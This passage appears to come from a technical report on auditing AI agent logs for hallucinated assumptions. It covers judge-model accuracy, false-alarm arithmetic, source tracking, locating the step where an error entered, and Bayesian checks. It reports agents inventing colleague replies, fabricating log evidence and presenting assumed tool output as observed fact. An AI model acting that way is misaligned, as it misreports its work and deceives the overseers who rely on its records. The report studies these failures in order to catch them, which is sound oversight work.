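The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reported utility scores run from 0 to 1, so the judge's scores must have been rescaled to a maximum of 1, with 0.5 for an incomplete response. The share of incomplete responses is therefore 2(1 − HR − US). For GPT-4o, which has an overall HR of 0.339 and US of 0.569, this is about 18%.

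Overall hallucination rates ranged from 0.257 to 0.442. DeepSeek-reasoner had the lowest rate, but it was one of two models with incomplete runs. Among the models with complete runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.290. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give many incomplete responses. On the misleading bug explanations, DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated in only 5.3% of the snapshots, but its utility score of 0.518 implies that about 86% of its responses were incomplete.

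Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in use now. The rates also don't measure how often an agent invents something in ordinary work, because the snapshots were designed to induce it.

The pattern behind many of the zeros will probably outlast the specific rates. When something the agent needed was missing, it often acted as if it were there. It clicked a button that was not on the page, or made up a reply that a colleague had not sent. In one snapshot, a colleague asked which department had organised a meeting, and DeepSeek-chat answered "Engineering" although nothing in the record indicated that. Given the same snapshot, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. Another agent could not get a chat window to work and decided to complete a project plan with assumed roles and salaries. An auditing agent would make the same kind of error if a scan timed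 out and it filled in the services that such a host usually runs.

### Agreement with human labels

To validate the judge, Zhang and colleagues compared three models with human annotators on 160 samples, spread roughly evenly over the three scores. A judge that guessed at random would get about a third right.

| Accuracy of the judge | o4-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
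| On all samples | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| On the hallucinated samples only | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.806 |

o4-mini, the judge that produced the benchmark's results, thus missed about one hallucinated action in five. Its scores were also not entirely consistent. Two more runs with random sampling switched on matched the original scores on 84.9% and 81.9% of the samples. Reordering the parts of the prompt gave agreement of 87.5% and 77.5%.

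The validation does not include a false-alarm rate, but the other figures give an upper limit. If a third of the samples were hallucinated, o4-mini must have scored about 26% of the rest wrongly. Some of these errors will have been confusions between scores of 1 and 2, which are not false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is between zero and 26%.

This judge also has an easier task than one that audits ordinary runs. Its prompt includes a description of the problem, such as a statement that part of the goal is unachievable, along with the rationale, the action and one or two other items. For the misleading bug explanations, the prompt even includes the correct repair, which the agent did not have. The judge only has to decide how the agent responded to a known problem, whereas in the audit it would first have to work out from the record whether there was a problem at all. An accuracy of 0.76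 is therefore probably optimistic for that use.

### Detecting unsupported premises in planning

The agent part of the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues is closer to this harder job, and its models are more recent. The researchers took real agent trajectories from five public datasets and had language models alter one turn in each to introduce an unsupported premise in the agent's planning, a wrong tool call, or a misreading of a tool's result. The models then adjusted the later turns to keep the conversation coherent. Three models from different families rated every altered trajectory, and the benchmark includes only those that all three rated highly. This produced 6,743 pairs of original and altered trajectories in English and 8,291 in Chinese.

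The planning errors are the nearest published match to the SSH assumption. In one, an agent has to identify a film with a certain actor. The altered rationale is to search Australian productions first, because the actor is Australian and "local actors often star in domestic genre productions". This reason is a general belief that nothing the agent has observed supports. The search order is still sensible, so a judge that accepted the rationale would not be making a gross mistake.

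Fourteen models judged whether a trajectory contained a hallucination. The test set was balanced, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English at 72.36%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.28%. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.55%, while the other thirteen models scored between 45.55% and 54.90%, close to chance. Some of the difficulty comes from the data. People who inspected samples found 92.19% of the alterations valid in English but only 84.10% in Chinese, but bad labels on that scale cannot account for a score of 50%.

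Planning errors were the hardest to detect. On average, the models caught 73.3% of them, compared with 82.4% of faulty tool calls and 83.9% of misreadings. Since overall accuracy was low despite these detection rates, the models must also have raised many false alarms. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated trajectories caught and the share of clean ones passed. If the models caught about 80% of the hallucinated trajectories, they must also have flagged about 44% of the clean ones (if the detection figures cover only English) or 61% (if they cover both languages). These false-alarm rates apply to whole trajectories, and the rate for a single step would be lower.

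The judges could answer "uncertain" for half a point, but no model did so on more than 2.2% of the agent trajectories in either language. On fabricated encyclopedia entries in the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer more than 90% of the time in English. An unfamiliar name seems much more likely to make these models answer "uncertain" than a gap in an agent's record.

The evidence that the scores carry over to natural hallucinations is weaker than the paper suggests. Qiu and colleagues ran the same models on *AgentHallu* (2026), a set of annotated trajectories in which a run counts as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong. Across models, recall on the two benchmarks correlated strongly (0.87), but accuracy did not (0.17, not statistically significant). A good score on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge will separate good runs from bad ones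 in practice. Small judges trained on the artificial errors improved on the benchmark's own test set but got worse on agent trajectories from outside it.

The successors to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better. Until someone tests them, it is reasonable to assume that a general-purpose judge finds most hallucinated assumptions but also raises many false alarms.

### When most flags are wrong

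False alarms matter more when hallucinated assumptions are rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 2,000 steps and 100 of them (5%) contain a hallucinated assumption. If the judge catches 79% of these, as o4-mini did in *MIRAGE-Bench*, and wrongly flags 10% of the other steps, it flags 79 steps correctly and 190 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucinated assumption | 79 | 21 | 100 |
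| Does not | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 269 | 1,731 | 2,000 |

Only 79 of the 269 flags, about 29%, are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of steps with a hallucinated assumption, r is the judge's recall (the share of those steps it flags), and f is its false-alarm rate (the share of all other steps it flags).

Even if the judge caught all 100, only 34% of its flags would be correct, because the 190 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% at the original recall would raise that share to 68%. An operator who can improve either recall or the false-alarm rate, but not both, should normally work on false alarms, unless a missed assumption could do serious harm.

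The judge also distorts the overall rate, flagging 13.5% of the steps in the example when the true share is 5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) derives the same result for content moderation, where the false-positive rate dominates the relative error when violations are rare. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction, recovers the true share as (p − f)/(r − f), where p is the share of steps that the judge flags. In the example, this gives (0.1345 − 0.10)/(0.79 − 0.10) = 0.05. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines a correction of this kind with a confidence interval.

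The corrected hallucination rate for *MIRAGE-Bench* depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, which is missing. The judge found that GPT-4o hallucinated in 33.9% of the snapshots. Given the judge's recall of 0.789, the true share would be 43% if it raised no false alarms, but only about 15% if it raised them on 26% of the snapshots without hallucinations. The correction applies only to totals, so it can't be used to identify which of the 269 flags are wrong.

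### Beliefs that the judge and the agent share

If the agent assumes that a small company's SSH server is outdated because such servers often are, a judge trained on similar text may well make the same assumption. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather their own evidence, explains that a judge relies on its priors when the text it is given lacks the facts it needs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family.

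Using a judge from another model family is cheap and probably worth doing, but the evidence that it reduces shared errors is mixed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges compared pairs of responses in three datasets. In one dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, and in another they shared slightly fewer.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were worth 3.51 at most. In the nine-judge panel, all the judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.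 In about half of the confusions on these items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". A panel that labels rationales may therefore unanimously call an unsupported claim contradicted.

A more direct remedy is to require the judge to quote a passage for every claim it calls supported. An assumption that the judge shares with the agent has no passage in the pool to quote, and a program can check that each quotation occurs there. The judge can still quote a real line that does not establish the claim, such as "22/tcp open ssh" for "the server is outdated", but a person can then easily see the error.

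A judge that is asked for evidence may not follow it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that give one-sided verdicts on claims with evidence on both sides. In one condition, the judge listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. For most of the claims that received a one-sided verdict, the judge had listed the counterevidence. So it seems better to let a program apply part of the rubric. If the judge cannot supply a passage, the program records the claim as unsupported, regardless of the verdict.

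### Plausible inferences

Judges also accept claims that are merely close to the evidence. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) tested this with answers that either contained a required statement or replaced it with a sentence about a related point. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited the statement 10.4% of the time when it was absent and rejected it 0.1% of the time when it was present. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges recognised fewer than a quarter of invalid outputs.

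This seems to conflict with the many false alarms in the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, and with GPT-4.1's tendency to reject correct tool calls in the work of Saeidi and colleagues. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since a judge told to check off required content may be more lenient than one told to find hallucinations. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), in which judges label each step of tool-using agents, found that some judges missed small factual mistakes in long texts, and some marked correct steps as wrong because they read too much into the rules or applied constraints that did not exist. No study here varies the instruction alone, so the role of the instructions remains a guess.

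The operator has to find out whether a particular judge tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. A good way to do this is to test the judge with distractors. For the line "22/tcp open ssh", a test set could pair the supported claim "port 22 accepts connections" with near misses such as "an SSH server with password login answers on port 22". The share of near misses that the judge accepts measures its leniency, and the share of supported claims that it rejects is its false-alarm rate. The rubric can then state the inference rule that the judge gets wrong, with one supported and one unsupported claim as examples.

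### Evidence lost in long records

A network audit can produce a lot of output, and the line needed to check a claim may be hundreds of steps back. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two trajectories. Their accuracy was fairly stable for contexts below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Reading two trajectories at once probably made the drop steeper. In *AgentProcessBench*, accuracy per step was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on the longest quarter of the trajectories. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), the logs of current agents can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a larger context window does not necessarily make them easier to analyse.

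The judge should therefore see less text, but still everything relevant to the claim. For a claim about one host, a program can select the task text and every observation of that host in chronological order. Omitting a relevant line, such as a notice about the software that names no host, makes a supported claim appear unsupported.

Alternatively, the judge can search the log with tools. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested such judges on long computer-use tasks and found that locating the relevant evidence and working out what it implied both contributed to a correct verdict. Tools improved some judges and had no effect on others.

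*Agent-as-a-Judge* recommends that judges query the state of the environment when the supplied text is not enough to decide. That is right for judging whether the agent completed its task. But when a judge is checking whether a rationale is supported, its tools should only be able to read the log up to the step in question.

### Sampling for human review

All these remedies leave errors that only a person can find, and human review is a better reference when people check individual flags as well as error rates. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim and counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided that claim. A manual review of 25 apparent false alarms found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. The benchmark by Qiu and colleagues could have the same weakness, because it treats the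 original trajectories as clean when they may contain errors. If they do, the false-alarm estimate of 44% to 61% is too high, though nobody has established by how much.

A reviewer who finds no instance among 25 random cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 12%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when no instance is found in n cases.

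Reviewing only the flagged steps does not show how many assumptions the judge missed. In the illustrative audit, a person who checks all 269 flags will find the 79 real assumptions but not the 21 missed ones, which are spread over 1,731 unflagged steps. If the reviewer also reads 100 of the unflagged steps and finds nothing wrong, then by the same rule up to 3% of all unflagged steps, or about 50, could still contain a hallucinated assumption. Planting known errors in copies of real logs takes less work as a way to estimate recall, although the link between artificial and natural errors is weak here as well.

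A validation applies only to the judge it tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges of different sizes and successive releases, and found that upgrading the model did not always make it more reliable. An operator who replaces the judge halfway through a series of audits may therefore see the measured rate of hallucinated assumptions change even though the agent has not. Running both judges on the same human-labelled sample before the switch lets the operator distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the agent.

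## Finding the step at which a false assumption entered

An agent can use an assumption many times after first making it. Suppose the auditing agent has run only the basic port scan and writes at step 3, "The SSH server on host 12 is outdated." By step 6 its record has grown long, so it writes a summary to work from, which includes the line "Host 12: SSH server outdated." At step 9 it drafts the audit report and writes, "As established earlier, host 12 runs an outdated SSH server." The agent now states its guess as a finding, although it has learned nothing about the server since the port scan.

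A judge model that accepts the whole record as evidence will pass step 9, because two earlier passages match the claim. Requiring a quotation doesn't help, since the judge can quote the summary word for word. Each time the agent repeats the assumption, it adds another passage to quote, so the judge is most likely to pass the assumptions the agent has relied on most.

Some agents discard old observations after summarising them. An agent that no longer has the scan output cannot go back to it and find that it never gave a version. A summary can also present a hypothesis as a fact by leaving out a word. If the agent wrote "may be outdated" at step 3 and "outdated" in its summary at step 6, the false assumption entered at step 6.

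### Recording the source of each claim

The remedy is to use only the evidence pool and record what supports each claim. A claim may rest on an earlier claim, as long as the chain eventually reaches an outside source, either the task text or an observation.

Let S(c) be the set of items that claim c rests on, each of which is either a passage from an outside source or an earlier claim. The claim is *grounded* if S(c) is not empty and every item in it is an outside passage or a grounded claim. Claims that only cite each other are therefore never grounded. A claim must be grounded to be supported, but each inference along the chain must also be sound.

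| Step | Claim | Rests on | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The SSH server is outdated | nothing | no |
| 6 | Summary: port 22 is open | scan output, step 2 | yes |
| 6 | Summary: the SSH server is outdated | claim at step 3 | no |
| 9 | Host 12 runs an outdated SSH server | summary, step 6 | no |

The summary contains one grounded claim and one ungrounded claim, so the program has to record sources for each line of it.

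Tool output can contain the agent's own earlier claims, such as notes it saved to a file and later reads back. If the notes include the sentence "the SSH server is outdated", reading them provides no evidence about the server. The same applies to a ticket the agent opened or a message in which a second agent passes on a guess. The logging program therefore has to label everything the agent writes to files, tickets or memory with its original source, and keep that label attached when the text comes back.

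### Tracing a false result backwards

With these records, a reviewer can trace an error to its origin.

1. Start from the failed result or the false statement.
2. List the claims it depends on.
3. Look up what each claim rests on. If it rests on an earlier claim, go back to that claim and repeat this step.
4. If it rests on an outside passage, check whether the passage establishes it.
5. Stop at the first claim with nothing behind it, or at one that misstates its source.

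Suppose the administrator replies that host 12 has all its patches. The reviewer traces the false finding at step 9 back to the summary, and from there to step 3, where the claim has no support. If the claim was only a hypothesis at step 3, the reviewer moves forward to the step where the agent first stated it as fact. A result may depend on several claims, so the reviewer has to trace every branch, and more than one may end in an invented claim.

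Sometimes every branch ends in a real passage that the agent did not write, and the result is still false. The observation itself may then have been misleading, as when someone has altered a version banner, and the false assumption did not originate in any sentence the agent wrote.

When the correct answer is known, a trace can also start from there. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an agent that receives the true cause of a computer failure and tries to build a chain of evidence to it from anomalies in the data. It then compares this chain with the original system's reasoning. If the evidence was there but the system reasoned incorrectly, the system's error counts as a "reasoning gap". If the agent finds no such chain, the error counts as "data ambiguity". The SSH error in the audit would count as data ambiguity, because the agent that made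 it needed another observation.

Tracing only failures will miss lucky guesses. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that diagnose cloud failures, includes examples in which an agent named the right component and cause after collecting incomplete evidence. Every important finding in an audit report is therefore worth tracing, including those that turn out to be true.

### How well models locate the step

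Without source records, the only way to find where a false assumption entered is to read the trajectory. *AgentHallu*, published in January 2026, tests whether language models can do this. A model has to detect whether a trajectory is hallucinated (meaning its final answer is wrong), locate the step responsible and explain the error.

The benchmark defines the responsible step by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let y(τ) be the answer that trajectory τ produces and y* the correct answer. Replace step t with a correct version, let the agent continue from there, and call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The hallucinated steps, and the step that the model must name, are then

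H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

t* = min H(τ)

In the audit, correcting any one of steps 3, 6 and 9 would remove the false finding, so H = {3, 6, 9} and t* = 3. Ten graduate-level annotators checked suggestions from language models against the trajectories and traced errors back to their origin, but they did not rerun the agents to test whether a correction would remove the error. Before discussion, they agreed on whether a trajectory was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases but on the responsible step in only 77.9%, so the step is hard to identify even for people who know the right answer.

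The 693 trajectories come from seven agent frameworks and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. They average 7.6 steps, and 443 contain hallucinations. The benchmark sorts these errors into five categories with 14 subcategories. The table shows how often models located the right step when they received the whole trajectory at once.

| Category | Trajectories | Errors included | Five proprietary models (%) | Eight open models (%) | Random guessing (%) |
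|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | invented facts, subgoals that do not fit the task | 26.9 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Retrieval | 82 | wrong queries, wrong material, misleading summaries | 34.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning | 118 | factual, mathematical, scientific and general inferences | 54.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Human interaction | 73 | wrong information from the user | 47.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Tool use | 103 | missing, unnecessary or conflicting calls, wrong arguments | 11.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
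| All | 443 | | 35.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 41.1%. The other proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored between 32.7% and 36.3%. The open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, two versions of Qwen3, three of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3) scored between 1.6% and 21.2%. The median of all thirteen was 19.0%. The models' explanations were also weak, with a best average of 2.4 when GPT-5 graded them on a five-point scale.

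A model can lose points on these scores either by passing a hallucinated trajectory or by flagging it but naming the wrong step. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the hallucinated trajectories and 18% of the clean ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 81% and 52%. Each model found the right step in about 51% of the hallucinated trajectories it flagged. Gemini therefore leads because it flags more of the hallucinated trajectories, but it also flags about half of the clean ones. The 51% figure is more relevant to a reviewer who already knows that a result is false, although the step may be harder to find in the trajectories that the models missed.

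The benchmark is harder than ordinary work because the easy cases were removed. Four models judged each candidate trajectory, and those on which all four agreed were discarded. All four are among the thirteen models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current models may well do better.

Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. Even the best model on this category, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 19.4%. *AgentHallu* suggests this is because models have trouble tracking the state of the environment. Another likely reason is that 32 of the 103 cases are missing tool calls, which leave no false sentence to identify. The SSH assumption could count as a planning error, because the agent invented a fact, or as a tool-use error, because it failed to run a version scan.

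A search for unsourced claims would miss the error in about a fifth of the hallucinated trajectories, because the agent's claims there have an outside source that is wrong. The error came from the user in 73 of these trajectories and from incorrect material the agent retrieved in another 18.

Misleading summaries account for 46 trajectories, more than half of the retrieval category. These trajectories show that errors enter through summaries, but not how often, because the benchmark deliberately balances its categories. They also seem to involve summaries of retrieved material, whereas the summary at step 6 of the audit condenses the agent's own record.

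Longer trajectories made the task harder. GPT-5 located the step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more. The average for three models fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Some of this decline is expected because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from. The longest trajectory has 43 steps, and a network audit can easily take more.

Showing the trajectory one step at a time helped all three models tested this way. The model reads the trajectory up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, stopping as soon as it finds a hallucination.

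| Model | Whole trajectory (%) | Step by step (%) | Input tokens, whole | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.0 | 35.9 | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 31.2 | 5,017 | 15,630 |

GPT-5's 42.7% is the highest score in the benchmark under either method. The models did not get better at detecting whether a trajectory contained a hallucination, so the gain came from locating the step more accurately. This may be because a judge that has read only the first three steps cannot mistake a later copy of the assumption for its origin.

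The weakness of this method is that a single false alarm ends the search. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, each independently, it has a 74% chance of reaching step 7 without a false alarm, but only a 12% chance of reaching step 43. In a long audit, it seems better to let the judge continue after each flag and give the reviewer the full list of flags.

### Invented evidence in root-cause analysis

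*AgentHallu* looks for one responsible step in each failed run, but a real run may contain many unsupported claims. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) shows how common they can be in root-cause analysis, the work of finding the fault behind a computer failure. Language models received the alerts from a single fault in a cloud application and had to propose three possible causes, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path by which its effects spread, and a justification.

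The study tested six open models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 300 fault cases from two applications. In some runs the model had no tools and answered in one pass from the alerts and a full description of the system. In ReAct runs the model called tools one at a time to inspect the system, and in Plan-and-Execute runs it wrote a plan first and revised it along the way. After 48,000 runs, GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the reasoning records for 16 kinds of failure. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, gives the percentage of records with each failure.

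| Failure | One pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3 | 85.1 | 69.8 |
| Unsupported causal link | 83.9 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| Blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence | 37.7 | 29.4 | 24.3 |
| Misread measurement | 31.1 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 27.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Cause placed after its effect | 26.3 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
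| Internal contradiction | 14.6 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
| Blaming the component that reported the symptom | 13.5 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Logical fallacy | 11.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 |
| Arithmetic error | 5.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Settling on one hypothesis too early | 3.5 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Excessive speculation | 0.3 | 22.2 | 20.9 |
| Keeping a claim after contrary evidence | 0.1 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Repetition without progress | 0.0 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
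| Treating an assumed tool output as fact | 0.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The 85% figure is the share of records in which at least one of the three hypotheses has the failure, not the share of unsupported claims. The models had to give three hypotheses even when they were confident of only one. Still, nearly half of the records cited at least one alert, measurement or log entry that the judge could not find in the data. A program could catch many of these by looking up each cited alert.

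The last row of the table shows an assumption spreading within a single run. In the example given to the judge, a model writes, "I cannot call the tools; I will assume the log shows ERROR: connection refused." Its final answer then presents the log entry as something it observed. A reviewer who read only the first step might let the assumption pass because it is stated openly, while one who read only the final answer would see what looks like a quotation from a log. To catch the error, the judge had to look for a real tool message behind the claimed output, the same check that source records make possible.

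The 7.1% and 5.6% are upper limits on how often this happened, because the judge also flagged records in which the model imagined a tool's output but did not use it in the final answer. Both figures are also uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 labelled records and reported high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but a sample that size would contain only about two cases of this failure.

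Runs with an assumed tool output were less than a third as likely as other runs to trace the fault along a path that exists in the application. Yet in ReAct runs, Riddell and colleagues found this failure more often alongside correct diagnoses than wrong ones. This may reflect which models were prone to it, since the Qwen models committed many procedural failures but also diagnosed comparatively well. In Plan-and-Execute runs, the failure was more common alongside wrong diagnoses, but most of those runs had also hit an execution error. These results show that an agent can name the right cause and support it with invented evidence, though they don't suggest that inventing tool output helps.

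Keeping a claim after contrary evidence was more clearly harmful. Diagnoses in runs with this failure were at least 45% less likely to be correct. In one of the study's examples, a model guesses which machine a service runs on. A tool's output then shows that the service runs on a different machine, but the model still bases its final answer on the guess.

### Choosing the step to repair

The reviewer should usually start correcting at the earliest step where the agent stated the false claim as fact. If that is step 3 and the claim appears again at step 9, correcting only step 9 leaves the assumption in the agent's summary, and the agent can pick it up again at step 10. Correcting step 3 is enough only if the agent then reruns every later step. If it continues from step 9 instead, the reviewer also has to correct the summary and any notes.

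The right repair depends on the error. Deleting "the SSH server is outdated" leaves the agent without the information it needs, so it is better to insert a version scan at step 3. If the agent kept the claim after reading a notice that contradicted it, it made two errors, inventing the claim at step 3 and failing to drop it after reading the notice. Fixing only the first would correct this report, but the agent might still ignore the next notice.

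Models often name the wrong step, so a reviewer should treat a model's answer as a candidate and check it against the sources. Based on *AgentHallu*'s definition, the reviewer can also test the candidate directly by correcting that step, letting the agent continue in a test copy of the environment and seeing whether the result changes. The agent might avoid the error by chance in a single rerun, so the reviewer needs several reruns with the correction and several from the same point without it.

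Once the origin is known, a reviewer can follow the same source records forwards to find later conclusions that relied on the false assumption. If the agent used "host 12 is outdated" to decide that host 13, set up on the same day, was outdated too, the finding about host 13 also needs rechecking, even though nobody has questioned it.

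## Testing an assumption against what the environment does next

The finding about host 13 needs rechecking because it depends on a guess about host 12, but the guess may have been right. To find out, the reviewer has to look at what came later, such as a version query, an upgrade that did or did not change anything, or a reply from the administrator. Such an *outcome* can show whether an unsupported claim was true, but the claim remains unsupported at the step where the agent wrote it.

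### Four combinations of support and truth

| Claim when written | Outcome | What the reviewer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | true | The agent read its record correctly, and the record was right |
| Supported | false | The observation was misleading or out of date, or the inference rule was too lenient |
| Not supported | true | The agent guessed and was lucky, and the claim keeps its label |
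| Not supported | false | The agent guessed wrong, and every finding that rests on the claim needs correcting |

When a supported claim turns out to be false, reviewers should examine the observation and the inference rule before blaming the agent. If one kind of observation repeatedly leads to false claims, reviewers should stop accepting it as support.

An agent that guesses without evidence makes the same mistake whether or not the guess turns out to be right. Suppose an agent calls every SSH server outdated, meaning that the server lacks available security fixes, as soon as a port scan lists port 22 as open. Outcomes will confirm 90% of its claims on a neglected network where 90% of the servers are outdated, but only 10% on a well-kept network where 10% are. The agent did the same thing on both networks, so a reviewer who scores it by outcomes is measuring the share of servers that are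 outdated.

A hypothesis that proves false needs no correction, provided the agent treated it as one.

The outcome must reflect the server's state when the agent made the claim. If the administrator installed the fixes an hour later, a subsequent version query shows a patched server even though the agent was right that it was unpatched. The agent's own action can also destroy the evidence. A successful upgrade replaces the old version, so the reviewer can't check what was installed before unless the log recorded it. Many claims never have an outcome to check against, and the reviewer should list these as unresolved instead of counting them as true.

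### Updating with Bayes' rule

Most outcomes make a claim more or less likely without settling it. *Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a claim after a result, based on its probability before the result and how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Let π be the probability, before a check, that the server is outdated. Let r be the share of outdated servers that the check detects, and f its false-positive rate, the share of up-to-date servers that it wrongly reports as outdated. After a negative result,

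P(outdated | negative) = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose π is 20% and f is 2%. For a check that detects 90% of outdated servers, the result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.784), or about 2.5%. For one that detects 30%, it is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.784), or about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 servers, 200 of them outdated.

| | Check that detects 90% | Check that detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
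| Outdated, positive result | 180 | 60 |
| Outdated, negative result | 20 | 140 |
| Up to date, positive result | 16 | 16 |
| Up to date, negative result | 784 | 784 |
| Probability of "outdated" after a positive result | 92% | 79% |
| Probability of "outdated" after a negative result | 2.5% | 15% |

A positive result from either check is fairly convincing. A negative result from the stronger check nearly rules the assumption out, but one from the weaker check leaves about three quarters of the original suspicion in place. An agent that writes "the server is up to date" after the weaker check has replaced one unsupported claim with another, though "the server is probably up to date" would be supported. Before the stronger check, reviewers need to decide whether a remaining 2.5% is small enough to call the claim established.

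The calculation is simpler with odds. The initial odds that the server is outdated are 1 to 4, and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is about 0.10 for the stronger check and 0.71 for the weaker one. A result that is equally likely whether or not the server is outdated has a factor of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

It would take seven independent negative results from the weaker check to refute the assumption as firmly as one from the stronger check. When an agent repeats the same check, the results are usually not independent, because the check misses the same things each time.

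The starting probability is often a rough estimate, perhaps from the company's previous audits. If it were 50% instead of 20%, the probabilities after a negative result would be about 9% and 42%. A reviewer who is unsure of the starting probability can try several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Failed actions and direct queries

When an agent acts on a guess and treats the result as a test of that guess, the test is often weak. Suppose the agent assumes that the server is outdated and starts an upgrade, but the upgrade changes nothing. This would happen if the server were already up to date, but also if it were outdated and the agent lacked permission, its package list was old, or the administrator had frozen the package at its current version. The more likely these other explanations are, the less the failed upgrade counts against the agent's assumption.

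In one example from the business-software benchmark *Agent-Diff*, an agent had to read a file, but its download command did not follow the server's redirect, so every download came back empty. It would have been wrong to conclude from this that the file was empty.

Some failures are much more informative. In another run, an agent opened a message channel and received its identifier, but used an invented one two steps later. The service could not find the channel and returned an error. A wrong identifier almost always produces this error and a correct one rarely does, so the error is strong evidence against the agent's claim.

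Querying the installed version tests the SSH assumption better than attempting an upgrade. The agent queries the host's package manager and compares the full version string, including the suffix, with the distributor's security notices. The query has fewer ways to fail than an upgrade and is informative whatever the result. It also leaves the server unchanged, while an upgrade based on a guess may interrupt a service that needed no upgrade.

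Some evidence suggests that looking things up helps agents more generally. For eight of the nine models in *Agent-Diff*, runs in which the agent responded to a problem by looking up the correct value scored about 7 to 28 points higher than the model's other runs. For most models, runs in which the agent retried the same action unchanged scored lower. These are correlations, and task difficulty may explain part of them.

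Comparing only the main version number would bring back the problem of backported fixes, which people run into too. In a support article on its OpenSSH packages, Red Hat describes a security officer who, after an audit, wanted an upgrade from version 4.3 to at least 5.2.

Scanners that look for a sign of a flaw instead of the flaw itself can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) describes scans for vulnerabilities in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Seven reports were false positives, although the source code in all seven cases did contain remains of an old version of the library. In one of these projects, the library had become optional and was no longer the default.

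The same scanner read only a project's own files, so it could not detect that two patched releases of another program depended on a component that still used a vulnerable copy of Log4j. A negative result from such a scan is much weaker evidence about the whole program than about the files it read.

### Successes with another cause

A successful action can mislead in the same way as a failed one. Suppose the agent writes "logins are slow because the SSH server is outdated" and upgrades the server, and logins become fast again. The upgrade also restarted the service, and the restart may have fixed the problem.

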